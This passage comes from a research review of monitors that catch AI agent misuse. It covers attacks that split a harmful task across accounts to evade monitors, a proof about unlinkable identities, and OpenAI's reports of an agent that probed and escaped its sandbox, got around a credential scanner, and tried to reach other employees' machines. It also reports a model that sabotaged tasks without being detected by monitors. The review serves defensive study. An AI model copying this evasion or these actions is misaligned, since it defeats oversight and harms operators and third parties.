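Most monitors caught nearly all the attacks but raised the alarm too soon. The monitor with the best timing, which extracts suspicious quotations and then scores them, placed its first alarm in the right interval for only half the attacks. Part of the problem is how timing is scored. The monitor that judges overall intent often flags the user's request just before the agent's first harmful step, and if those alarms count as well-timed, it does about as well as the monitor that judges actions.

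Other early alarms came during preparation. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 and found that many came at steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. Stopping a real attacker early does no harm, but a user who makes the same preparatory requests for an ordinary reason is wrongly blocked.

A monitor can also score well on a test because the benign tasks are easy to tell from the attacks. Pramod and colleagues built a harder comparison by copying each attack partway and then having the agent refuse. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most models, even though the agent had done nothing harmful. An operator might not mind these flags, since the user did ask for something harmful, but the monitors seem to be responding partly to how a conversation sounds.

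A malicious user would be hardest to distinguish from someone who has a legitimate reason for the whole sequence of requests. A security team running an authorised phishing drill might make the same requests as a criminal, and then access to the whole conversation doesn't help a filter tell them apart.

### Unrelated tasks in between

Pramod and colleagues also inserted unrelated benign requests into the attacks. The share of attacks caught fell by only one to five percentage points across the monitors they ran on Gemma 4, much less than the drastic drop in the workshop paper.

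The newer test, by Pramod and colleagues, used more tasks and newer models but less padding. In Chen and colleagues' version of the attack, every second request is unrelated to the harmful task. Pramod and colleagues put an unrelated request in each gap between harmful-task requests with a probability of one half, which gives about half as many interruptions. Their result shows that current monitors tolerate some padding, but not how well they would do against an adversary who adds much more.

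### False alarms and cost

A 10% false-alarm rate is high for a real service. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks. A monitor that catches 96% of attacks and flags 10% of everything else would produce 96 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, most of their main monitors on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many benign conversations received the highest scores.

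Rereading earlier requests also takes more computing time. For seven requests, a filter that reads each one once does seven readings, while a monitor that rereads the whole list each time does 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. For a conversation of 72 messages of equal length, the totals are 72 and 2,628. The gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because some monitors run only on certain messages. Monitoring also delays the user if the agent has to wait for each verdict.

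*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that judges a model's reply in the context of the conversation. An earlier system had checked prompts and replies separately. The first version of the new classifier used about 50% more computation than the earlier system. Anthropic then added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The final system also reuses the main model's internal computations, and it needs less than a fortieth of the computation the first version used.

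It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. But it looks for jailbreaks used to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A monitor that has to infer the purpose of any sequence of office or coding tasks must allow for a much wider range of innocent behaviour, so it may not be able to keep its rate that low.

### Pieces outside the conversation

All the sequential monitors above receive every piece of the attack. An adversary can prevent that by starting a new conversation for each piece. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with DeCompBench, a set of 253 harmful agent tasks designed to be split. A language model divided each task into an average of about six pieces. Three guard models judged the pieces one at a time and rated about 97% of them benign.

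The researchers gave the agent the pieces in order and cleared its conversation history after each one, to imitate an adversary who uses a different account every time. Files and database entries stayed in place, so later pieces could build on earlier ones. A monitor that reads a single conversation does not track those files and entries.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
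| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Harmful task fully completed, six agents | 0–3% | 43–68% |
| Harmful task fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any one piece, so the agents had several chances to refuse each task. The six agents in the first and third rows included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake with the software. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused nothing but couldn't complete any of the tasks, so an adversary would still need a stronger model to carry them out.

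They tested no defence, so their results don't show how well a sequential monitor would work with access to all the pieces. A provider might give it that access by keeping one record per user across conversations, but they point out that an adversary can use several accounts or several companies' models.

Even a complete record of one person's requests might not be enough to catch the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied, in which an adversary splits a task between a strong model and a weak one. The adversary can run the weak model on their own computer, where no provider monitors it. The strong model's provider could then read every request that person ever sent it and find only the harmless half of the task.

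## Requests spread across many accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that ran largely on its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsors the attackers.

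The attackers gave Claude what Anthropic calls "small, seemingly innocent tasks", each of which looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. The attackers' own software kept the overall plan and collected results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

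Anthropic reveals little about how it found the campaign. Its report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack and says that investigators banned accounts over the next ten days as they identified them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions. That is plausible, since the investigation led to several accounts, but Anthropic's report doesn't describe it. The report also doesn't give the number of accounts or explain how the attackers divided the work among them.

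Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the story either. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could look for. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second". At the peak there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so some of the 80% to 90% of the work it did was worthless.

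Anthropic has published two follow-ups. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. They gave the group behind the campaign the maximum risk score, 100, though it had used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed in how it chained the techniques together, which a list of techniques doesn't record. Anthropic devised the scoring method, and Claude did part of the grading. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

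### A record for each user

The monitors in the previous section read only one conversation. A broader defence keeps a record of each user across conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for testing such defences.

They needed questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses, because otherwise an adversary has no reason to split up the question. They had a language model rewrite questions from an existing biology and cybersecurity test into more dangerous ones, then discarded any that failed either condition or that capable models answered differently. They kept about 1% of the 4,800 candidates, including 50 biology questions.

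Splitting questions into parts helps most against models with the strongest defences against single requests. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions and assembled the replies, the figure rose to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. Splitting had no such advantage against models that refuse less, and several jailbreaks did better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

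Brown and colleagues then measured how well monitors could detect the split questions. They used AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A guard model that read one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

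One stateful defence scores every prompt a user sends and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A language model reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is trying to do something harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller trained guard model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the saved prompts are of limited use to a judge that can't reason about them. Large numbers of harmless prompts still increased false alarms.

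All this assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user. When someone spreads requests across accounts, the provider lacks *linkage*, evidence that separate requests or accounts belong to one actor. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary could use several accounts. They argue, without testing it, that opening them takes money and effort and may leave suspicious patterns.

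### Grouping requests across accounts

The 2026 paper on cross-account monitoring, which shares several researchers with the benchmark, tries to do without a known user. Its premise is that requests that serve the same goal tend to resemble one another, even when they come from different accounts. For each new request, the monitor works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation around it, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
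2. A second model converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing groups. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious by itself, or its group has built up enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier entries in the group. It then allows or refuses the request.

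Comparing requests with group centres keeps the system fast. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 500 groups, the system makes 500 comparisons for each new request instead of 100,000. The judge reads only a small fraction of requests, and about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary conversations, mostly with coding agents. In each campaign, one model divided the work among several agents that didn't know the overall goal. An ordinary monitor, which read each conversation separately, caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about a fifth of the distributed ones at a similar false-alarm rate. The table compares the two monitors at higher false-alarm rates, where the ordinary one also catches more attacks.

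| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the higher traffic level, the cross-account monitor catches about eleven more campaigns in every hundred than the standard monitor, with the same number of false blocks. It can instead catch the same share as the standard monitor with less than half the false blocks. That is still a considerable number of false blocks for a real service. In a stream of 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a false-block rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 benign conversations.

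The definition of "caught" is also generous, because a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker could have continued from another account. The monitor does tend to refuse sooner than a standard one. At the setting that catches 85.0% of campaigns, 99% of campaigns got through at most about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%.

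Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its internal scores and groups. They found that differences in wording could split one campaign across several groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found, to their surprise, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try variants of it from one account after another.

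Brown and colleagues write that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse". It helps when the pieces of an attack leave enough similar evidence to group and benign traffic doesn't obscure it. An attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still complete part of a task.

### Two worlds with the same record

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what any monitor could achieve if the service had no reliable sign that the accounts belong together. They start with a harmful task that needs three pieces, A, B and C. Each piece is harmless alone, and ordinary people ask for it too.

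Suppose three accounts each request one piece of a harmful project. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on a private computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who never meet. If the service receives the same requests from the same accounts at the same times, its records are identical in both cases.

A monitor gives the same verdict whenever its state is the same, so it makes the same decision at each request in both worlds. This is true even if it has unlimited memory and can identify exactly which piece each request supplies. If it answers all three requests, it helps three honest users in the second world but allows the harmful task to be completed in the first. If it blocks one, it stops the attack in the first world but refuses an honest user in the second.

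The service can't solve this by enlarging the filter state, because Sun and colleagues already include in it everything a service could work out from its own traffic. The service computes draft replies, classifier scores and the model's internal activations from the requests, so they are the same in both worlds and don't help.

### The price of stopping an attack

A service could still block some requests without knowing whether they come from one attacker using many accounts or from unrelated honest users. The value of doing so depends on how many honest users it must turn away in order to stop a given share of attacks.

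Suppose that, for each piece *i*, the attacker sends one request and *c*ᵢ ordinary users each send one for the same thing. The key assumption is that, given everything on record, each of these *c*ᵢ + 1 requests is equally likely to be the attacker's. The attacker needs every piece and gets one try at each, and no request supplies more than one piece.

Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the monitor blocks the attacker's request for piece *i*. The monitor can't distinguish that request from the others, so on average it blocks each ordinary request for the piece with the same probability. It therefore makes *c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ false blocks on that piece, on average. The rest takes three steps:

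1. The attack fails if the monitor blocks at least one piece. The probability of this, *r*, is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃.
2. Let *d* be the smallest of the *c*ᵢ, which is the number of ordinary users who want the least popular piece. The expected number of false blocks, *B*, is *c*₁*q*₁ + *c*₂*q*₂ + *c*₃*q*₃. That is at least *d* times the sum in step 1, and so at least *d* × *r*.
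3. Therefore *r* is at most *B*/*d*, and the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − *B*/*d*.

If the service protects several tasks, each has its own *d*, and *D* is their sum. To hold attack success on every task down to some level *s*, the monitor must stop each attack with probability at least 1 − *s*, which costs at least *D*(1 − *s*) false blocks altogether. The lowest success rate it can guarantee across all the tasks is

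attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

A monitor can reach this limit by flipping a single coin that lands heads with probability *B*/*D*. If the coin lands heads, the monitor blocks every request for the least popular piece of every task. Otherwise, it allows everything.

Take one task with three pieces, each of which ten ordinary users also want. There are 30 ordinary requests, and *D* is 10.

| Expected false blocks | Share of ordinary requests | Attack success |
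|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 90% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 0% |

Full protection means refusing all ten legitimate users who want one particular piece. For partial protection, refusing only some requests for that piece works slightly better than spreading refusals over all three pieces. If a monitor blocks each request for that piece with probability 0.3, it makes three false blocks on average and the attack succeeds 70% of the time. If it instead blocks every request independently with probability 0.1, it makes the same number of false blocks on average, but the attack succeeds 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time.

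*D* depends on the least popular piece. If only two ordinary users want piece C, *D* falls to 2, and two refusals stop the attack completely. The result is therefore most discouraging for tasks made entirely of common pieces, such as routine programming, and much less discouraging for a task with one rare piece that the service can identify.

### When ordinary users are recognisable

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks related to hacking. Commercial models refuse each task when asked for all of it, and a weaker model with its refusals removed can't complete the tasks alone. The tasks need 365 pieces in total. Language models wrote 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, and the researchers kept a request only if the code it produced passed the same tests as the attacker's code. For this collection *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack means refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 benign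 requests, or 17.54%.

That figure applies if ordinary users, like the attacker, use accounts the service has never seen. Suppose instead that all the ordinary requests for a piece come from one established account, such as a software company's, while the attacker's come from new ones. The monitor can then choose one piece per task and refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. The company has one request refused and none after that. In the three-piece example, the number of benign requests refused falls from ten to one. In the full collection, the share refused falls to 0.80%, or one benign request for each of the 91 tasks.

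This is the most favourable arrangement. The researchers also tried many random assignments of ordinary requests to accounts, letting the monitor refuse 1% of those requests. Attack success was above 80% in half of these arrangements.

### Retries

The monitor's advantage shrinks if people can try again after a refusal. To stop an attacker who is allowed *R* attempts, it has to block all of them. But honest users retry as well, so each one it shuts out now costs *R* refusals instead of one. If the monitor may refuse a share β of all benign requests, the lowest attack success it can reach is

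1 − β / (*u* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)β)), or zero if that is negative,

where *u* is the share of ordinary users it would have to shut out to stop every attack. In the favourable arrangement *u* is 0.80%. With β at 1%, the monitor stops every attack when there is one attempt. With two attempts, attack success is 37.09%, and with sixteen it is 92.10%.

Some of that rise occurs because the limit counts refused requests, so a user whom the monitor refuses sixteen times counts sixteen times as much as one it refuses once. If the service instead counts each refused honest user only once, the number of attempts drops out of the formula and retries alone do no damage. A provider that cares how many customers it turns away might reasonably prefer to count users.

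A second effect, which doesn't depend on the count, is that an attacker learns from each verdict what passes, while the service doesn't learn whether a refusal was correct. Suppose each attempt at a piece has an independent 30% chance of passing. An attacker who needs three pieces would get all of them 2.7% of the time with one try at each, and about 92% of the time with up to ten tries at each. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, an adversary who learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't.

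### Tests of actual monitors

Sun and colleagues also tested eight monitors that a service could run in practice. They limited false blocks to 1% of the benign requests that match an attacker's and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Within those limits, the best monitor let 97.64% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. On types of task the monitors hadn't been tuned for, at least 99% of attacks succeeded after one attempt and 100% after two.

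The researchers gave another monitor a perfect list of which piece each request supplied, and had it keep a ledger of the pieces it had released. The results depended entirely on whose pieces were recorded in the same ledger, so weak understanding of the requests isn't the main reason monitors miss these harms.

| Who shares a ledger | Attack success | Matching benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
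| Everyone | 0% | 22.34% |
| Accounts the service can link | 100% | 0% |
| Accounts whose answers one person really combines | 0% | 0% |

The global ledger in the first row treats all users as one person. Once A and B have been given out, even to different users, nobody may have C. The loss is this high partly because the ledger has to decide as requests arrive. With hindsight, the loss would have been about 17%. A service would want the method in the last row, but that method requires information the service doesn't have.

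One of the eight monitors was modelled on the cross-account design of Brown and colleagues, and within the limits it blocked nothing. This is weak evidence against the original design, because the judge was a small two-billion-parameter model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost all the matching benign requests, those characters contained only an introduction, and the question came later. A stronger judge that read the whole text might do better, though the proof still limits what it could achieve when attackers and ordinary users are indistinguishable.

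### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Brown and colleagues conclude that monitoring across accounts clearly helps, while Sun and colleagues conclude that it can't both protect reliably and keep false blocks low. The two results are compatible because each paper compares the attacker with a different group of people.

In the cross-account experiment, the benign traffic comes mainly from people who want something else, such as a bug fixed in an ordinary program, so the monitor can succeed by noticing that several sessions share a suspicious subject. Sun and colleagues remove that clue by pairing every attack request with benign requests for the same code. A false block in their test usually means refusing someone who asked for essentially the same thing as the attacker, which hardly ever happens in the cross-account experiment.

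The papers also differ on whether an attacker's requests can be linked across accounts. Brown and colleagues allow the attacker any number of accounts but expect the requests to share traces of their common goal, which help link them. Sun and colleagues assume that any remaining traces are just as likely to appear in requests from unrelated users.

The two papers' limits on false blocks are hard to compare because the 1.47% is a share of whole conversations, each of which gives the monitor many chances to refuse something, while Sun and colleagues count single requests. It isn't obvious which limit is stricter for unrelated traffic. The definitions of success differ even more. One paper counts a single refusal as catching the campaign, while the other lets the attacker try again and counts a loss only if some piece never gets through.

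Neither paper measures real traffic. Sun and colleagues point out that public data don't reveal who combines answers outside the service, so nobody outside the companies can say how often ordinary users happen to want the pieces of an attack. The 2025 espionage campaign was probably closer to the conditions in which the monitor works. It generated thousands of requests, and sessions aimed at the same victim must have shared details. Among honest users, it most resembled security firms testing their clients' systems, and there are far fewer of those than programmers in general. A more patient group with a less distinctive task would be closer to the conditions of the proof.

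### Evidence from outside the requests

The proof covers only what a service can learn from its requests and from the accounts it can already link. Sun and colleagues list several kinds of evidence and control that the proof does not cover, and note that these reduce users' access or privacy.

The most direct defense is to get better at linking accounts that belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and cite the rules that require banks to identify their customers. If every account needs a verified person behind it, one attacker can no longer pose as three unrelated users so easily. But then everyone has to prove their identity, including people who have no documents and people with good reason to ask a medical or legal question anonymously. The provider also ends up with a record of everything each named person has asked, which a government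 could demand or a thief could steal. A privacy-preserving credential would reduce this problem by letting users prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are, though somebody still has to check each person once. Checks at one company also don't link accounts at another unless the two share records, which spreads the same private data more widely.

A service can also make it harder to open new accounts and try repeatedly by charging fees, imposing waiting periods or limiting the number of requests. These measures keep the number of attempts small, and the retry results show how much that matters, but they don't reveal who combines the answers. They also burden honest newcomers, and a fee is harder on a student than on a state intelligence agency.

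A provider could also track where answers go. If an agent runs on the provider's own machines, the provider may be able to record where the agent sends its results and notice that three sessions deliver to the same place. Customers would have to accept closer surveillance of their work. The provider cannot track plain-text answers this way, because users can copy them anywhere.

Finally, the service can limit what any account can do by narrowing an agent's permissions or reserving some abilities for approved users. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic has done some of this. New safeguards check requests one at a time and block plainly prohibited activity, such as writing ransomware, and a verification programme covers security work that both attackers and defenders do. The company is also developing ways to detect long automated sequences of steps, which blocks on single requests would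 miss.

Attackers can steal verified identities. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole the keys that companies used to access AI services, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Every request they sent with it carried a real customer's identity, so even perfect linkage would have tied the attacks to the company whose key was stolen.

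## A long-running agent whose steps each looked acceptable

An agent can produce a harmful result through acceptable steps even when no attacker has split up the task. It may meet obstacles while working towards its user's goal and keep looking for ways around them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes this happening on the company's own systems.

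In these cases, one agent took all the steps in one session, so nobody had to work out whether separate requests belonged together, which was the main difficulty in the previous section. A monitor still has to interpret a long record, and do so before the harm occurs.

### What OpenAI observed

OpenAI had designed the internal, general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

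Blocking single actions, or asking the user to approve them, had worked partly because earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox (the closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach). One block was usually enough to stop an attempt by those models, but the new model often kept trying.

In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later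 record entries cite it.

In another case, a scanner that checked individual strings for credentials blocked the model's first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. It then allowed a series of steps whose result nobody would have approved. The model had told the user, and written in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. The record contained these statements and the earlier refusal, but the scanner's state included neither.

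The contest case fits the pattern less well, because leaving the sandbox was itself forbidden. A filter that detected the escape could have blocked it without a record of the earlier steps. The scanner case is closer to the retries in the previous section, where an attacker learns from each refusal what the filter will allow.

A veto also leaves the agent's aim unchanged. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with rules on individual tool calls (requests an agent makes to outside software). The rules reduced leaks of private information in all six, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. The test's design almost guaranteed that second result, because a model learned of the rules only when one of its calls was blocked, and a single attempt was enough to count against it.

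### A monitor that reads the whole trajectory

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. The main addition was a monitor that checks the session's whole *trajectory* (the trace so far) for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

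OpenAI also let users see more of what happened in long sessions and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it retrained the model.

To test the monitor, OpenAI went back to a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, and ran it again with the new safeguards. They caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gives three examples of such misses:

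- The model started a second coding agent with a setting that skips approval checks, though it didn't need that setting.
- It explored other machines under its owner's name without a good reason, and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out.

Whether the last of these is minor depends on whether one counts the attempt or the outcome.

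The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no detection rate and no number of runs. It acknowledges that the replays weren't exact repeats, because the model behaves somewhat randomly and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. A run without an alarm could therefore be one in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the replays used the retrained model. Because the environments came from known failures, the test can't show how well the monitor detects new kinds of failure or how often it interrupts ordinary work.

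OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This could mean that none occurred or that the monitor missed it.

### After the July post

OpenAI has since made this approach standard practice. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's September flagship model, OpenAI monitors the full trajectories of all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including the model's written reasoning. The monitor pages staff who can stop the work. A similar monitor covers customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

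In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI has some reason to worry about the second possibility, because it found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors detecting them.

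Those were adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions. But the result matters for trajectory monitors in general. The model in the scanner case said what it was doing, and detection is much harder when the only evidence is a series of ordinary-looking commands.

Anthropic and Meta have related projects. Anthropic's work on detecting long automated sequences, described in the previous section, is aimed at outside attackers. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a component that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and aborts the task if it finds them.

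### Guards that read the history before each step

A different design still checks one action at a time but takes the history into account. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a guard model that runs before every tool call. Its input is the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, and the agent's proposed call. It outputs whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call stems from a third party's attack, and whether the call itself is safe, controversial or unsafe.

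The second question concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a web page or file and the agent mistakes it for instructions. The guard sends its findings back to the agent, which can then choose another way to finish the task. Mou and colleagues compared this with aborting the task. They used GPT-4o as the agent and tested it on a benchmark of ordinary office tasks with injected instructions.

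| Response to an alarm | Injected tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56% | 27% |
| Abort the task (LlamaFirewall's design, with TS-Guard as its checker) | 1% | 21% |
| Send feedback to the agent | 1% | 43% |

Both responses stop nearly all the attacks, but only feedback lets the agent recover and do what the user wanted. Giving the agent the guard's full analysis also worked better than giving it only the safety rating. On a second benchmark, with a different agent, injected tasks succeeded 7% of the time with the full analysis and 26% with only the rating.

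These results may not carry over to OpenAI's case. Mou and colleagues trained and tested the guard on harmful requests and prompt injections, where the harm originates with a user or an attacker. OpenAI's model had a legitimate request and no attacker. In the contest case it did follow a third party's instructions over its user's, but those instructions were innocent. Feedback could even backfire with such a model. An explanation helps an agent misled by planted text return to its task, which doesn't require the forbidden action, but an agent looking for a way past the guard could use the same explanation to find one.

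### Whether the two designs differ in principle

If a trajectory monitor runs before an action takes effect, it can have the same information as TS-Guard: the request, everything the agent has done so far, and the proposed action. With the same filter state, the two designs could enforce the same rules. Both are stateful monitors like Schneider's security automaton, with a language model in place of the transition rules.

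A step-level guard can serve as a trajectory monitor if an alarm on any step counts as an alarm on the whole trajectory. The reverse also works if the trajectory monitor checks whether the record would still be acceptable with the proposed action added at the end.

The practical differences between the designs are when they review actions, whom they alert, and what they assess. A review after the fact can take the consequences into account but can't prevent them, and OpenAI's post doesn't specify how often its monitor checks a session. TS-Guard alerts the agent, while OpenAI's monitor alerts a person. A guard that assesses only the next command may overlook a gradual change of purpose even though its input contains the evidence.

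Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, provide evidence that one model can judge both completed trajectories and proposed next steps. They trained a small guard to do both and compared it with other models on three sets of trajectories and two sets of single steps. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Completed trajectories | Single steps, with history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
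| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG, a guard for completed trajectories | 74.1% | 52.5% |

The two columns come from different cases, so they don't show which job is harder. But the large general-purpose models do about equally well at both jobs, as does the guard trained for both, while the two specialised guards do well mainly at the job they were designed for. This suggests that the specialised guards' uneven results come from their training rather than from a basic difference between the two kinds of judgement.

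When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to protect a working agent on two prompt-injection benchmarks, it cut the attackers' average success rate by 77% and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.8 percentage points.

### How well monitors read a completed record

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can still misjudge it. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories, about half of them unsafe. In some, a risk enters early and takes effect only several turns later. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It identified the source of the risk in only a third of the unsafe trajectories, which matters if users rely on the alarm to know what to look for.

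Guard models made for moderating chat did far worse. One of them, Qwen3-Guard, flagged two of the 497 unsafe trajectories. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports similarly poor results on ATBench and on TraceSafe, a benchmark of multi-step tool use (Chen, Huang and colleagues, *TraceSafe*, 2026). Three guard models had macro-F1 scores, which average performance on safe and unsafe cases, of 36 to 61 on ATBench and 35 to 48 on TraceSafe. Calling every ATBench trajectory safe would score about 33.

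Part of the problem may be that guards have trouble reading tool-call logs, which are largely structured data rather than the prose that chat moderation deals with. According to a blog post, *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, guards' scores on TraceSafe correlated strongly with their skill with structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks.

None of this work directly tests OpenAI's problem. TraceSafe places a risk in exactly one step of each record, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out in a survey of such datasets. Zheng and colleagues discarded any planned training example that didn't have exactly one unsafe action. ATBench labels only whole trajectories, so it doesn't show whether a monitor could have raised the alarm in time. A monitor could do well on all of these and still miss a sequence in which no step is bad by itself.

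### When no step is decisive

If no single step marks the beginning of the harm, it isn't clear when a monitor should intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by marking two points in each of 1,139 synthetic trajectories, and an alarm is well timed if it falls between them. The first point is the earliest sign of danger, such as a warning that the files an agent is handling are critical. The second is the step after which the harm can't be undone, such as a command that deletes them without confirmation.

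Sun, Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, which on average interrupted too early in 47% of trajectories and too late in fewer than 1%. The best, GPT-4o, stopped inside the window and correctly named the type of risk in 41% of trajectories. Its lead means little, because GPT-4o also did the first round of labelling, though people later checked the labels. Every trajectory leads to a hazard, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on safe work. Many of the smaller models seemed to react to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, these models lost most of their ability to anticipate danger.

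*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports much better timing. Its test uses coding agents that go wrong at one marked step, and an alarm is on time if it comes at that step or within the next three. A language model that read each step in context caught 95% of the bad runs, and 89% of those alarms were on time. A set of 847 text patterns caught 86%, but only 23% of its alarms were on time, no better than picking a step at random. Most of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong.

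The same alarm would score differently on the two benchmarks. If a monitor pauses an agent at a warning sign, before any violation, the pause counts as perfectly timed in PASTABench and as a false alarm in StepShield. Which standard is right depends on how disruptive an interruption is. If an alarm ends the task, early alarms are very disruptive. OpenAI's monitor only pauses the session, so an early alarm causes fairly little disruption while the user is at the keyboard. A pause just after the user has gone home could leave the agent idle all night.

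The contest case suggests that there can be a long time in which to intervene. The model spent an hour testing its sandbox before it published anything, and a pause at any point in that hour would have been soon enough, but closing the submission after publication was too late.

### Very long records

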